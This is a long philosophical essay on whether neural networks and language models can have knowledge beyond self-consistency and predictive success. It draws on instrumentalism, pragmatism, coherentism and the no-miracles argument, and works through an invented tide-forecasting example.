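# Whether learned systems can have knowledge beyond self-consistency and predictive success

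## The question and the ideas it depends on

A neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers run the program on examples, and an automatic procedure keeps changing the numbers to make the outputs more accurate. The large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT are neural networks, and so are many programs that forecast weather or predict the shapes of proteins. People often say that such a system "knows" that Paris is the capital of France, for instance, or how a certain protein folds.

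Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how seriously to take the word "knowledge" when it is applied to trained networks. It is fairly easy to check whether a network's answers agree with one another (coherence, or self-consistency) and whether its predictions are correct on cases it wasn't trained on (predictive success). The question is whether a network can know anything in a sense that goes beyond these two properties, and if so, what else that knowledge requires and how anyone could detect it.

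This question is about knowledge, not consciousness. The two topics are related, since some theories of justification appeal to a subject's experience. But in most work on networks, researchers ask whether something inside a network is accurate about the world, and they can answer that without deciding whether the network feels anything.

### How a network learns

Each unit in a network adds up the signals it receives from other units, passes the sum through a fixed curve and sends on the result. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a procedure that is still used, in some refined form, to train most networks.

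The procedure is a loop. The network receives an input and produces an output, and the procedure compares that output with the desired one to get a measure of error. In the 1986 version the error is

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where y is what an output unit produced, d is what it should have produced, and the sum runs over all output units and all training cases. Then comes a backward pass. Starting at the output and moving toward the input, the procedure works out for every weight w how the error would change if that weight went up slightly. This quantity is ∂E/∂w. Finally, the procedure changes each weight by

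Δw = −ε ∂E/∂w

where ε is a small positive number. If raising a weight would raise the error, the weight goes down; if raising it would lower the error, the weight goes up. After many rounds, the connections that help to produce right answers have grown strong and the ones that get in the way have faded or changed sign.

Language models are trained with the same loop on a vastly larger scale, and the desired output is the next token (a word or piece of a word) in some existing text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), this first stage takes weeks or months and exposes a model to billions or trillions of examples. Developers then train the model further, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer, or correct outputs in mathematics and programming.

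The result is naturally described as a heap of reinforced associations, a description with a long history. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Associationist Theories of Thought* summarises Hume's version of associationism as the view that the more often an organism has met two things, the more often thoughts of them will arise together. The neuroscientist Donald Hebb later proposed that connections between neurons grow stronger when the neurons work together. The Nobel Prize's *They used physics to find patterns in information* (2024) counts this idea among the basic rules for updating artificial networks. The 1986 procedure fits these ideas only loosely, because it responds to error and not simply to things occurring together. Still, "associations strengthened because they improved predictions" is a fair account of how the weights got their values.

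The account leaves open what the weights collectively represent. In an early example, Rumelhart and colleagues drew up two family trees with the same structure, one English and one Italian, each with twelve people. They wrote out the relationships as 104 facts of the form "Colin has-aunt" followed by the aunt's name. They trained a small network on 100 of these facts, and it then completed the remaining four correctly. Each person had a separate input unit, so nothing in the input marked who belonged to which generation. Yet when the researchers inspected the weights, they found one internal unit that mainly separated the English from the Italians, another that encoded a person's generation and another that encoded the branch of the family.

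Four held-out facts are a weak test, but the example is useful because it contains both sides of the later dispute. Rumelhart and colleagues wrote that a network "can be said to 'know'" the facts if it produces the right third term, which judges the network only by its outputs. They also made a claim about the network's internals, reporting that its internal units had come to represent features of the families.

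### What knowledge traditionally requires

Philosophers have long asked what separates knowing something from merely being right about it. On the traditional analysis, as set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001), someone knows a proposition when it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it.

The third condition is meant to exclude luck. Suppose William flips a coin and, for no reason, feels certain it will land tails. It does. His belief was true, but nobody would say he knew, because nothing connected his certainty with the coin. Even justification may not exclude luck completely. The Indian philosopher Dharmottara, writing around 770 CE, imagined travellers who mistake a mirage for water, then find real water under a rock when they reach the spot. Their belief was true and they had a reason for it, but they seem to have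 been lucky. Edmund Gettier made such cases famous in 1963. Few epistemologists now think the three conditions are enough for knowledge, and no proposed fix has been generally accepted, so the debate about networks starts from an unfinished definition.

The truth condition is the easiest to apply to a network, and the belief condition is harder. A network produces "Paris" after "the capital of France is", but whether any state inside it counts as a belief depends on what beliefs require. Colin Radford argued that even people can know something without believing it. He described a man, Albert, who thinks he is guessing in a history quiz but gets most of the answers right because he once learned them. Radford held that Albert knows the date of Queen Elizabeth's death without believing it; others reply that he has a tacit belief. Some philosophers also recognise a lightweight sense of "know"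 that doesn't require justification. A teacher who asks how many pupils know the capital of Austria may just want to count the ones who say "Vienna". If a network's correct answers count as beliefs, many networks know a great deal in this sense. The dispute is about whether they know anything in the stronger sense, which does require justification.

The training loop matters most for justification. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (Reynolds, 2026) compares two sources of the sentence "This sample contains 3.2 mg of lead." One is a calibrated instrument, whose errors can be detected using its logs and reference standards. The other is a text-only language model, which produces the sentence because numbers like that are common in laboratory reports. The sentence may be true in both cases, but the sample could not have affected the model's output. According to reliabilism, a family of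 theories of justification, whether the sentence is justified depends on how often the process that produced it yields truths.

Some philosophers think the search for justification in a network is misguided. Yildirim and Paul (2023), in *From task structures to world models*, granted language models "instrumental knowledge", which they define by what a system can do, and asked how far this might come to include models of the world. Goddu, Noë and Thompson (2024), in *LLMs don't know anything*, replied that a language model is a tool, like a map or an abacus. A map doesn't know the way home, even if the person using it does. They also objected that predicting a pattern doesn't require understanding its causes. Someone who watches lights on a wall cycle through green, yellow and red can predict the next colour without knowing that a traffic light outside produces the pattern, or what would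 change it.

These two objections differ in what could count against them. If being a tool rules out knowledge, no experiment on the inside of a network could count against the first objection. We can still ask whether what a network contains is accurate, as we can of a map. The objection about causes is easier to test, because it implies that a system can forecast a pattern well and still fail when the source of the pattern changes.

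An origin in prediction cannot by itself rule out knowledge. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *How do neurons know?* traces animal knowledge to evolution favouring nervous systems that predicted from past correlations, which they do by mapping the parts of the world that matter to the animal. Animals also act and live with the results, and Goddu and colleagues base much of their case on this.

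### Three standards in one invented example

Suppose a harbour trains a network to forecast its tides. The network receives the date, the hour and the last few days of readings from a water gauge. It predicts the height of the water for each hour of the coming day and the times of high and low water. On most coasts, high water returns about every 12 hours and 25 minutes because the moon passes overhead about 50 minutes later each day.

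A version of the network could put high water at noon and midnight every day of the year. Its answers would be fully consistent with one another, with hourly heights peaking at the stated times and low water falling halfway between. But the real tide comes 50 minutes later each day, so within a week the network would forecast high water at about the hour when the harbour is emptiest. Comparing its answers with one another would never expose this error, so someone has to check them against the actual tide.

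Now imagine a version that forecasts each hour of the coming day by copying the gauge reading from 24 hours and 50 minutes earlier, with a small correction for the recent trend. Its answers agree with each other and its forecasts are accurate, even on days that the engineers kept out of training. But the moon plays no part in how it works, and it would treat any signal with the same rhythm in the same way.

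A different network might forecast equally well by computing the moon's position from the date and hour, then deriving the height of the water from that position. This network meets a further standard, since it has an internal state that follows the moon and its forecasts depend on that state. On ordinary days the two networks' scores might be indistinguishable. If the gauge fails for a week, though, the copying network has no new readings to copy, while the other can still forecast the water's height.

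A network can represent the moon's position accurately and still forecast tides badly. For example, if engineers trained it on a bay with a different coastline, it could convert the correct position into the wrong water heights.

*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) makes the same distinction more generally. A network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs correctly may conform equally well to the rules "pointy ears mean cat" and "slitted pupils mean cat". Its correct answers do not show which rule, if either, describes its internal workings. Following the philosopher Martin Davies, Budding reserves the term "tacit knowledge" for cases where an internal structure that corresponds to the rule causes the answers. This standard requires more than correct answers, though whether meeting it deserves to be called knowledge is controversial, as Budding grants.

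### Looking inside, and changing the conditions

A representation is an internal state that stands for something in the world and can be accurate or inaccurate about it. If the tide network's internal state for the moon's position runs an hour ahead of the real moon, it misrepresents the moon. A world model is a larger structure that mirrors the states and rules of the process that generated the data. For tides, it would include the positions of the moon and sun, how they move, and how they raise the water.

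Researchers often look for such things with a probe, a small model trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's internal activity. If a probe can recover the moon's position from the tide network, then that network's activity contains the information. But a successful probe may not distinguish the tide network from the copying network, because recent gauge readings also carry information about the moon's position.

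Researchers can go further by intervening, which means changing the internal activity and checking whether the output changes as they predicted. If they shift the internal state that tracks the moon by a quarter of the moon's daily circuit and the forecast high water moves by about six hours, the forecasts depend on that state. A related method edits what a network has stored. Budding reports an experiment in which Meng and colleagues edited a language model to associate the Eiffel Tower with Berlin instead of Paris. The model's answers on related matters also changed, and they now described a walk to the tower as passing the Brandenburg Gate.

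Other tests change the conditions a system faces and leave its internals alone. A distribution shift is a difference between the cases a system was trained on and the cases it meets later. Engineers normally hold back some of their data as a test set, and the success rate on that set is a fair estimate of future accuracy. But Grote, Genin and Sullivan explain in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that this is guaranteed only for new cases from the same source. Their example is COVID-19, which mutated until many of its early symptoms lost their predictive value. Some shifts reveal that a network was relying on the wrong feature all along. Budding recounts a case in which an image classifier recognised horses by a watermark that appeared on all the horse pictures in its training set. The test pictures came from the same collection, so the test score did not reveal the problem.

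### The kinds of evidence

Some of the evidence on the question is argument. Instrumentalists treat theories as tools for prediction, pragmatists explain truth or knowledge through what works, and coherentists justify beliefs by their fit with other beliefs. Each view gives some reason to doubt that a network lacks anything if its answers are consistent with one another and its predictions succeed. According to the opposing no-miracles argument, lasting success would be a miracle unless the theory or model behind it were at least roughly accurate. Mathematicians can make part of this debate precise by proving under which assumptions good performance requires a system to contain an accurate model.

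In some experiments, researchers train a network on a board game, arithmetic or simulated orbits, where they know the true rules and can compare them with the network's inner workings. Nobody can write down the full rules for proteins or weather, so researchers test those predictors by changing the conditions and seeing where the predictions fail. Researchers have also tried to pick out a language model's true answers by how well its answers agree with each other, which directly tests how far coherence can serve as a sign of truth.

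## Arguments that coherence and usefulness are enough

Instrumentalism, pragmatism and coherentism grew out of thinking about physics and human belief, so their implications for a neural network are not obvious.

People who say that a network "only predicts" can mean two different things. Some think that all knowledge is only prediction, so a network that predicts as well as a physicist knows no less than the physicist. Others think that prediction is all a network has and that real knowledge takes more. The two groups may agree on every fact about the network and still draw opposite conclusions about whether it has knowledge.

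### Theories as tools for prediction

The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave a classic statement of instrumentalism in a book on physical theory first published in 1906. He defined a physical theory as a system of mathematical propositions, derived from a few principles, that represents a set of experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible, and not as an explanation. *Duhem, Quine and a New Empiricism* (2010) calls this definition the quintessence of instrumentalism.

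Duhem divided the building of a theory into four steps. Physicists pick some measurable properties and give each a symbol. They connect the symbols with a few hypotheses, work out the consequences mathematically, and compare those consequences with experiment. The hypotheses can be arbitrary, provided they don't contradict themselves or each other. Duhem held that agreement with experiment is the only criterion of a theory's truth.

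He had a practical motive, which was to give physicists a theory they could share even when they disagreed about what matter was. Only one school, such as the followers of Descartes or the believers in atoms, could accept a theory that had to explain matter, but all of them could use one that only had to represent experimental laws. Such a theory would also save them effort, as the law of refraction does by replacing countless separate records of light bending.

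Much of Duhem's account fits a trained network. Its weights can take any values, and training scores them only by the network's outputs. But Duhem wanted a small number of principles, and a large network has billions of weights.

Duhem was also less of an instrumentalist than his definition suggests. He thought that a theory tends to become a "natural classification" as it improves. A zoologist who matches a fish's swim bladder with the lungs of other vertebrates is comparing abstractions, but calls the classification natural because the match reflects a real kinship between the animals. Duhem believed that the order a good theory gives to experimental laws likewise reflects a real order, although physicists could never prove this by their own methods.

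The philosopher Bas van Fraassen revived the anti-realist side of this tradition in 1980 with constructive empiricism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* (2008), he held that science aims at theories that are "empirically adequate", and that someone who accepts a theory need only believe that it is empirically adequate. Roughly, a theory is empirically adequate if everything it implies about observable things is true. For van Fraassen, a theory of electrons is about electrons and is either true or false, rather than being just a calculating device, but a physicist can accept it and work with it without believing that electrons exist.

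Experiments have found correlations between distant events that fit the models of quantum mechanics but not those of classical physics. Realists take this as a reason to believe in whatever quantum mechanics describes. In *Science does not describe reality*, van Fraassen takes it to show that the quantum models can accommodate the phenomena.

The main argument that coherence and usefulness are enough is that countless hypotheses could fit the same observations. Dieks, in *The Probabilistic No-Miracle Argument*, points out that these include many that no human will ever formulate. It would be surprising if the one scientists thought of were also true about everything they can't observe. Realists reply that lasting success needs an explanation, and van Fraassen answered that scientists discard the theories that fail.

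Empirical adequacy nevertheless requires more than a good test score. The harbour network that copied old gauge readings predicted every held-out day well, but it had nothing to copy once the gauge failed. The height of the water is observable, so a constructive empiricist would count that failure against the network. The moon is also observable, so a constructive empiricist can believe in it and has no objection to a network that tracks it. Constructive empiricism gives a reason for caution about unobservable things such as electrons, but it doesn't justify judging a network by its test score alone.

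### Truth as what works

The American pragmatists Charles Sanders Peirce, William James and John Dewey rethought what truth is. A common summary of pragmatism is "the true is the useful", but their views differed greatly, and the summary fits Peirce's worst.

In *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878), Peirce defined truth as the opinion that everyone who investigates is fated to agree on in the end, and reality as what that opinion represents. On this view, a belief can serve people well for centuries and still be false if further inquiry would overturn it. Peirce later renamed his doctrine "pragmaticism" to distinguish it from what others called pragmatism.

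In *Pragmatism* (1907), James accepted the dictionary definition of truth as agreement with reality and asked what agreement means in practice. He answered that an idea agrees with reality when it guides people well in dealing with it, over the long run and on the whole. In his example, a starving man lost in the woods finds what looks like a cow path and follows it, thinking there must be a house at the end. The thought is useful, and the man is saved, because there is a house.

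James also noticed that people never check most of their beliefs. He wrote that truth lives mostly on a credit system. Beliefs pass from person to person like banknotes as long as nobody refuses them, but the system collapses unless somebody has checked directly. A language model trained only on text relies almost entirely on this kind of credit. Its sentence about the capital of France traces back to people who have been to Paris or dealt with the French government.

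Dewey preferred the term "warranted assertibility". In his *Logic* (1938), he argued that inquiry starts from an unsettled situation and ends when the inquirer has settled it by acting on it. The result is warranted if it resolves the problem that started the inquiry. When Bertrand Russell objected that false beliefs can have pleasant consequences, Dewey replied that the test had always been whether a result fits its problem, as a key fits a lock, and not whether its consequences are pleasant.

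These three accounts lead to different verdicts on a network. For Peirce, a good score today would be one piece of evidence about where inquiry will end. James's account is more favorable, since an output meets his standard if it keeps guiding people well over the long run. Dewey would ask whether the network inquires at all, and most predictors do not. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, notes that people usually give a predictive model its problem, its training data and its measure of success. King contrasts such models with Adam, a robot that studied yeast genes. Adam represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory equipment and revised the hypotheses' probabilities. King's topic is scientific autonomy, not knowledge, but Adam comes much closer than a protein predictor to what Dewey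 called inquiry.

The philosopher Paul Churchland objected to pragmatism that accuracy is what explains why some beliefs work, so it can't simply consist in their working.

More recently, Gordon Worley proposed on the internet forum LessWrong that a belief is true to the extent that it predicts what we experience. Many writers on the forum compare beliefs to a map and the world to the territory. In *The Map-Territory Distinction Creates Confusion*, Worley objected that this comparison assumes a territory before anyone has a way of telling what is true, and that every extra assumption is another chance to be wrong. We cannot avoid relying on experience, however, because even our doubts about experience rest on evidence from experience.

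One commenter replied with the example of the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Creatures inside a very large grid could never list the state of every cell, but they could be almost certain that a complete list existed and that all its entries obeyed the rules. Worley answered that their idea of the list would still be an inference made from inside the grid, and that they should be careful about building on it. That is good advice about how sure the creatures should be, but they could be mistaken about the grid only if there were facts about it for them to get wrong.

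The proposal also gives odd results for a language model. Text is the closest thing a text-only model has to experience. If many writers repeat that people use only a tenth of their brains, a model that has absorbed this claim will predict their sentences very well. Worley could correctly reply that the claim still mispredicts what a neurologist would see, but that reply makes the neurologist's experience the standard instead of the model's.

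### Naked prediction and "only correlations"

Statisticians and philosophers have applied these older views to machine learning. In *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, Hooker and Hooker (2017) described the output of a trained network as "naked prediction", meaning numbers with no account of what produced the data. Physicists traditionally derived their predictions from a model whose parts stood for something, such as atoms or fields, but a network can predict without such a model. If naked prediction can serve every purpose of science, scientists don't need theories about what lies behind the observations, and anti-realism prevails without further argument.

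Hooker and Hooker wanted to resist this conclusion, but they found most of the usual defences weak. Saying that interpretable models are simpler doesn't help much, because with enough data a network's predictions converge on those of the true model anyway. A physicist can apply the law of gravity from our solar system to another one, but a sceptic will say that people still only use the relation between inputs and outputs in the new system. The sceptic can give the same answer when a realist points out that physical theories also describe what could and could not happen.

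Hooker and Hooker thought one functional argument for realism might still hold. Some systems undergo bifurcation, a sudden change in their whole pattern of behaviour, and tiny differences can decide the outcome. Computer programs round numbers, so a learned predictor might be unable to capture such changes. They did not regard this argument as final. Their main defence of realism was that people value knowing what the world contains and how it works, whether or not this improves their predictions.

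The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* uses the history of astronomy to argue that prediction is not enough. Ptolemy's followers predicted the positions of the planets for a thousand years by stacking circles on circles, while Newton's single law covered the planets, falling apples and the tides. An instrumentalist can accept this contrast, because predicting apples and tides as well as planets is a predictive success, and Duhem already praised theories for condensing many laws into a few principles.

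The defence Hooker and Hooker settled on explains why people should want more than prediction, but it doesn't show that a network has nothing more. They wrote that in general nobody can assign a meaning to a network's internal states, but the 1986 family-tree network already had units that encoded a person's nationality and generation.

They also raised a harder problem for their own position. Suppose Newton had trained a network on astronomical data, and its internal treatment of gravity took hundreds of pages to print. No human could find the inverse-square law in it, but a Martian or a future machine might understand those pages easily, and it is unclear whether the pages would then count as an interpretable model. What people can read off a network may depend as much on the people as on the network. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning* examines a related dispute about whether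 networks can give humans explanatory understanding. A network could fail to do this and still contain an accurate model.

Bikić and Mukherjee (2024), in *Pragmatist Intelligence*, embraced the view that worried Hooker and Hooker. They drew on the neopragmatism of Richard Rorty, who rejected the idea that the mind mirrors nature. They argued that training selects whatever settings fit the target and produces successful "switching patterns" that represent nothing. They compared networks to pigeons trained to spot breast cancer in medical images. The pigeons had no concept of illness, but their pecking met the experimenters' standards.

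Like Budding, they warned that behaviour can fit a rule that nothing inside the system follows. But this doesn't support their stronger claim that the way networks are built excludes any mirroring of reality. Their argument shows only that a network's settings can fit the target without representing anything. Some settings might still represent something, and whether they do could differ from one network to the next.

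Their use of the word "true" is also a problem. They adopt the slogan that the true is the useful, yet they say that people who set their clocks forward to avoid being late have a useful false belief. That example only makes sense if a belief can be useful without being true.

Bikić and Mukherjee borrow from pragmatism but don't claim that all knowledge is like this. They say pragmatism has problems as an account of living beings but suits networks perfectly. They also worry that relying on networks could make science short-sighted, because a system that keeps only what is useful now would have thrown away number theory and knot theory before anyone found an application for them.

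Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026), in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, are more dismissive of networks. They mainly dispute the idea that networks are mysterious. In their view, engineers designed the mechanism and know which function the network is supposed to approximate, so talk of black boxes mostly helps to sell the technology. They also describe networks as souped-up statistical models that can provide only correlations, and as stores of data that embody no understanding of the world.

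"Only correlations" reasonably describes what the training procedure works with, but not necessarily what the trained network computes. Mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs as closely as one likes, which a single unit cannot do. In 2023 the writer Ted Chiang gave the example of compressing a file that contains a million worked sums. The most compact method would probably be to work out the principles of arithmetic and store a calculator program, which could then also do sums that were never in the file. Training may or may not find a general procedure like this in a given case, and neither Guest and colleagues' general description of networks nor the approximation proof can establish whether it does.

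Their position is also incompatible with the view that all knowledge is only prediction. If van Fraassen's physicist can do excellent science while believing only in what is observable, then leaving out hidden causes is not a defect in a network's science. Critics who call it a defect need to explain what else a knower must have. Those who grant networks "instrumental knowledge", as Yildirim and Paul do, at least leave room for a further requirement.

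### Coherentism and the isolation objection

People usually defend a belief by citing other beliefs, and defend those by citing still others. Coherentists think this process never reaches beliefs that need no support. They hold that a belief is justified by its place in a system of beliefs that support one another.

Laurence BonJour developed this view in *The Structure of Empirical Knowledge* (1985). He held that a coherent system of beliefs has no contradictions, many inferential links between its beliefs, and few unexplained anomalies. He applied coherence only to justification and took truth to be correspondence with the world, so he had to explain why coherent beliefs would be likely to be true.

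The isolation objection applies here, because a system of beliefs could be perfectly coherent and have no contact with the world. The tide table that put high water at noon and midnight every day was consistent but wrong. Worse, someone could shift every entry by one hour, or by two, and get other tables that are just as consistent. These tables contradict each other about when high water comes, and their coherence gives no reason to prefer any of them.

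BonJour replied that a system of empirical beliefs must allow for observation. Some beliefs occur to us without inference, such as the belief that there is a red book on the desk. BonJour required anyone who holds such a system to treat a reasonable variety of these spontaneous beliefs as likely to be true. The system then keeps gaining beliefs that its holder did not choose, and any of them could conflict with the rest. If it stays coherent and fairly stable for a long time, he argued, the best explanation is that it roughly matches the world.

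This requirement would rule out the bad tide table, since gauge readings would contradict it within days. But the reply no longer relies on coherence alone, because it infers accuracy from a system's continued success with new input, much as the no-miracles argument does. Critics also objected that a system can classify some of its beliefs as reliable observations when nothing outside it is causing them, as happens in a vivid dream. BonJour gave up coherentism in the 1990s.

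Donald Davidson gave a different reply in *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983). He agreed that only a belief can be a reason for another belief, but he denied that a believer could be wrong about nearly everything. An interpreter who wants to know what a stranger believes has to look at what causes the stranger's utterances. If the stranger regularly says "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, the interpreter should conclude that the word has to do with rabbits, not that the stranger has a false belief about teapots. In the simplest cases, beliefs are about whatever causes them. Davidson concluded that most of a person's beliefs must be true, so a new belief's coherence with them is a reason to accept it.

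If Davidson is right, no believer can be completely isolated, but an isolated system might have no beliefs at all. He argued similarly about machines in a 1990 essay on the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine. Typed answers alone could not show that the machine meant anything, he argued, because the judge could not see how its words were connected with things. A text-only language model is a difficult case for his theory. Text causes its internal states, which suggests that they are about text. But people wrote much of that text because of rabbits, tides and cities, so those things also cause the model's states indirectly. Davidson's principle doesn't say which cause in this chain determines what a state is about.

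### When agreement is evidence

A more modest defence of coherence treats it as evidence of truth. C. I. Lewis argued in 1946 that if several rather unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story becomes probable, because they would be unlikely to all invent the same one. BonJour used the comparison to support his own view.

Suppose three people report on whether a ship entered the harbour last night. Beforehand, yes and no are equally likely. Each person gives the right answer 60% of the time, whichever answer is right, and their mistakes are independent. All three say yes. The probability that they are right is

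0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / (0.216 + 0.064) ≈ 0.77

So agreement has raised the probability from 0.60 for a single witness to about 0.77. With ten such witnesses, it would be about 0.98.

But suppose two of the three just repeated the first. Their agreement was guaranteed, so the probability stays at 0.60. If there is an even chance that both copied, the probability rises only to about 0.64, because witnesses agree much more often when they copy, which makes their agreement evidence of copying.

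Reliability matters just as much. If each independent witness is right only 50% of the time, the calculation becomes 0.125 / (0.125 + 0.125), which is 0.50, and adding more such witnesses would not change the result. If each is right 40% of the time, their agreement on "yes" lowers the probability that "yes" is correct to about 0.23.

Lewis's argument is stronger when witnesses have many ways to be wrong. Suppose ten ships are equally likely to have come in, and each witness names the right one only 20% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other nine at random. If three independent witnesses name the same ship, the probability that they are right rises from 0.20 to about 0.56. But if each witness is right only 10% of the time, which is no better than guessing, their agreement leaves the probability at 0.10, so agreement helps only when the individual witnesses do better than chance.

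Erik Olsson pressed this point in *Against Coherence* (2005). He also proved a more general result, as Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann had done in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003). No measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, other things being equal. This holds even under conditions that favour the coherentist, where the witnesses are independent and each has some credibility.

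For example, suppose three witnesses each vouch for a different one of a story's three claims. Before they speak, story A has a 10% chance of being entirely true, a 30% chance of containing exactly one false claim and a 60% chance of being entirely false. Story B has a 10% chance of being entirely true, a 10% chance of containing exactly one false claim and an 80% chance of containing exactly two. If each witness is ten times as likely to vouch for a true claim as for a false one, the three reports raise the probability that the whole story is true to 77% for A and 85% for B. If each is only twice as likely, the reports raise it to 31% for A and 29% for B.

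Changing only the quality of the witnesses has reversed the order, although the claims in each story fit together as well as before. A score based only on how well the claims fit together would rank the two stories the same way both times, so it would be wrong once. Bovens and Hartmann therefore settled for a partial ranking, which leaves pairs like this one unranked.

The same conditions apply to a network's answers. If someone asks a language model the same question twenty times, the answers all come from the same weights and training text, so they are less like independent witnesses than like people who have all read the same newspaper. A majority vote can still help if the right answers agree and the wrong ones differ. But if the model has learned an error from its training text, asking it more times won't correct the error.

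## The argument that reliable success needs an explanation

A long run of correct predictions is harder to dismiss than agreement among answers, because it seems to need an explanation. Paul Churchland's objection to pragmatism starts here. He considered defining knowledge as any representation that produces successful behaviour, but rejected the definition because knowledge could then no longer explain the success. For example, people say that a pilot brought a ship in safely because she knew where the rocks were. If knowing where the rocks are just means having something in one's head that brings ships in safely, that explanation is empty. Churchland also found "success" too vague for a definition, and he pointed out that nobody can judge a single belief by its results, because beliefs guide behaviour only in combination. He preferred to compare what a brain or a network has learned to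 a map, which can be accurate whether or not anyone uses it.

The philosopher Teed Rockwell replied to Churchland using Churchland's own theory of the brain. In *Beyond Eliminative Materialism* (1998), he argued that as Churchland drew more on neural networks, he had moved toward "pragmatic pluralism", roughly the view that different accounts of the world can each be right for different purposes. Rockwell returned to the dispute in *How computational neuroscience revealed that the pragmatists were right* (2014), which opens with the passage where Churchland rejects the pragmatist definition. A pragmatist can add that a brain can compare its maps with the world only by using them.

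That is a good point about how a brain checks its maps, but Churchland was asking why some maps work. A better reply for pragmatists is to deny that truth explains anything. Wrenn's *Practical Success and the Nature of Truth* attributes this view to deflationists, who hold that truth has no causal power. They can say that James's starving man survived because he thought there was a house at the end of the path, and there was one. This explanation doesn't use the word "true", but it still mentions the house. So part of Churchland's objection survives, because an explanation of a success has to mention something besides the success.

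### The no-miracles argument

In the 1970s Hilary Putnam argued for scientific realism on the grounds that the success of science needs an explanation. Astronomers, for example, predict eclipses to within seconds. Putnam said such success would be a miracle if the theories behind it were not even approximately true. The truth of the theories would explain it, so he concluded that we should accept our best theories as at least approximately true.

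Sprenger (2015), in *The probabilistic no miracles argument*, separates two steps in this reasoning, the first from a theory's past success to its empirical adequacy and the second from empirical adequacy to truth. A constructive empiricist such as van Fraassen can take the first step without taking the second. For a network, even the first step is a large one, as the example of the failed tide gauge showed.

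Larry Laudan replied to the realists in 1981 with a list of theories that succeeded although the things they described don't exist. Physicists once explained heat as the flow of a fluid called caloric, and light as waves in an ether that filled all space. Physicians explained illness as an imbalance of four humours. Laudan believed that for every successful past theory whose central terms we still think refer to real things, one could find half a dozen successful ones whose terms don't.

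The ether is the most troubling of these examples because the theory made a surprising prediction that proved correct. Augustin Fresnel's account of light implied that a small round disc should cast a shadow with a bright spot in the middle, and François Arago looked for the spot and found it. Some realists answer that Fresnel's equations remained in use after physicists abandoned the ether, and reappear in the later theory of electromagnetism. On this view, known as structural realism, success is evidence that a theory is right about the relations between things, even if it is wrong about what the things are. This standard may suit a network better, because a network has relations between numbers but no vocabulary for describing what the numbers represent.

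Sprenger reports a different reply from Ludwig Fahrbach. The amount of scientific work doubles about every 20 years, so scientists have done at least 80% of it since 1950. Theories such as evolution and the periodic table have stayed stable since then. Laudan's examples come from the early period, when scientists had done only a small part of the work. Sprenger calls this picture very simplified but shows that long stability can strengthen the no-miracles argument. Such stability offers little help with AI models, which developers usually replace within a few years, before they could survive decades of attempts to overturn them.

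### Whether training explains a network's success

Van Fraassen offered a different explanation of scientific success in 1980, modelled on natural selection. Mice run from cats because mice that didn't run left few descendants, and this explanation doesn't require a mouse to have a correct theory of cats. Scientists likewise throw out theories that fail, so it is no surprise that the ones still in use succeed.

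Jarrett Leplin answered in 1997 with the example of the finalists at Wimbledon. The qualifying rules and the earlier rounds explain why the finalists are great players rather than mediocre ones, but not why these two people in particular play so well. Explaining that requires describing their technique, fitness and judgement, the qualities that got them through the earlier rounds.

Training explains why the engineers ended up with an accurate network, but not why a particular network gets tomorrow's tide right. People often make van Fraassen's point about neural networks, saying that nothing is left to explain because training kept changing the weights until the outputs were right. But training could have produced either of the harbour's two good networks, the one that copies old gauge readings or the one that computes the moon's position, and both would have scored equally well. To explain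 a particular network's success, one has to say what that network does and which facts about tides make that work.

In 2024, the philosophers Rowbottom, Peden and Curtis-Trudel made the same point about AlphaFold 2, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. They argued that it would perform just as well if it had come into existence fully formed, with no training history.

Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, defend a more careful version of the selection reply. Philosophers say that a theory accommodates evidence it was built to fit and predicts other evidence it gets right. An accommodated success is no miracle, because the way the theory was built explains it. A network's right answers on its training cases are accommodations. Pizzochero and Ratti argue that training selects for patterns, not individual cases, so a right answer on a new case is also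 an accommodation if the case contains only patterns found in the training data. On a case from a different source, a right answer is partly accommodation and partly prediction.

To illustrate this, they trained an image network to spot breast cancer in small patches of lymph-node tissue from one Dutch hospital. They then tested it on 34,904 patches from another, which prepared and stained its slides differently. For each new patch, they measured how far the network's internal activity was from its activity on the ten most similar training patches. On their scale, 0 means identical activity and 1 means as different as possible. The median distance was 0.11 for patches the network classified correctly and 0.19 for those it got wrong. They concluded that most successes depend on patterns that training selected for, and that the network tends to fail where those patterns no longer hold.

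They argue that this creates a dilemma for anyone who applies the no-miracles argument to AI. If success means prediction in the philosophers' strict sense, networks almost never achieve it. If accommodated answers also count, selection explains the success, so it is no longer miraculous.

Their measurement has a weakness, though, because it uses the network's own internal activity to decide how similar two patches are. If a perfect detector reduced every patch to a single fact, cancerous or healthy, every new cancerous patch would be at a distance of 0 from the old ones. All the detector's successes would then count as pure accommodation. We should therefore expect a low score from a network that had learned the right thing.

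Leplin's answer also applies to the dilemma. Pizzochero and Ratti explain the network's success by saying that it picked up patterns that recur in new tissue, which already credits it with something accurate about tissue. Selection explains how the network acquired this accuracy, and the accuracy explains why the network gets new patches right.

One of Pizzochero and Ratti's points marks a real difference between networks and theories. Einstein already had data on gravity when he predicted that the sun would bend starlight, so one might call his success an accommodation too. They reply that he also relied on principles that did not come from the data, such as the equivalence of gravity and acceleration, while the constraints on a network are generic. That description of networks fits their cancer detector better than it fits AlphaFold 2, whose designers built in facts about geometry and used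 the knowledge that proteins with a common ancestor tend to fold alike.

### The base-rate problem

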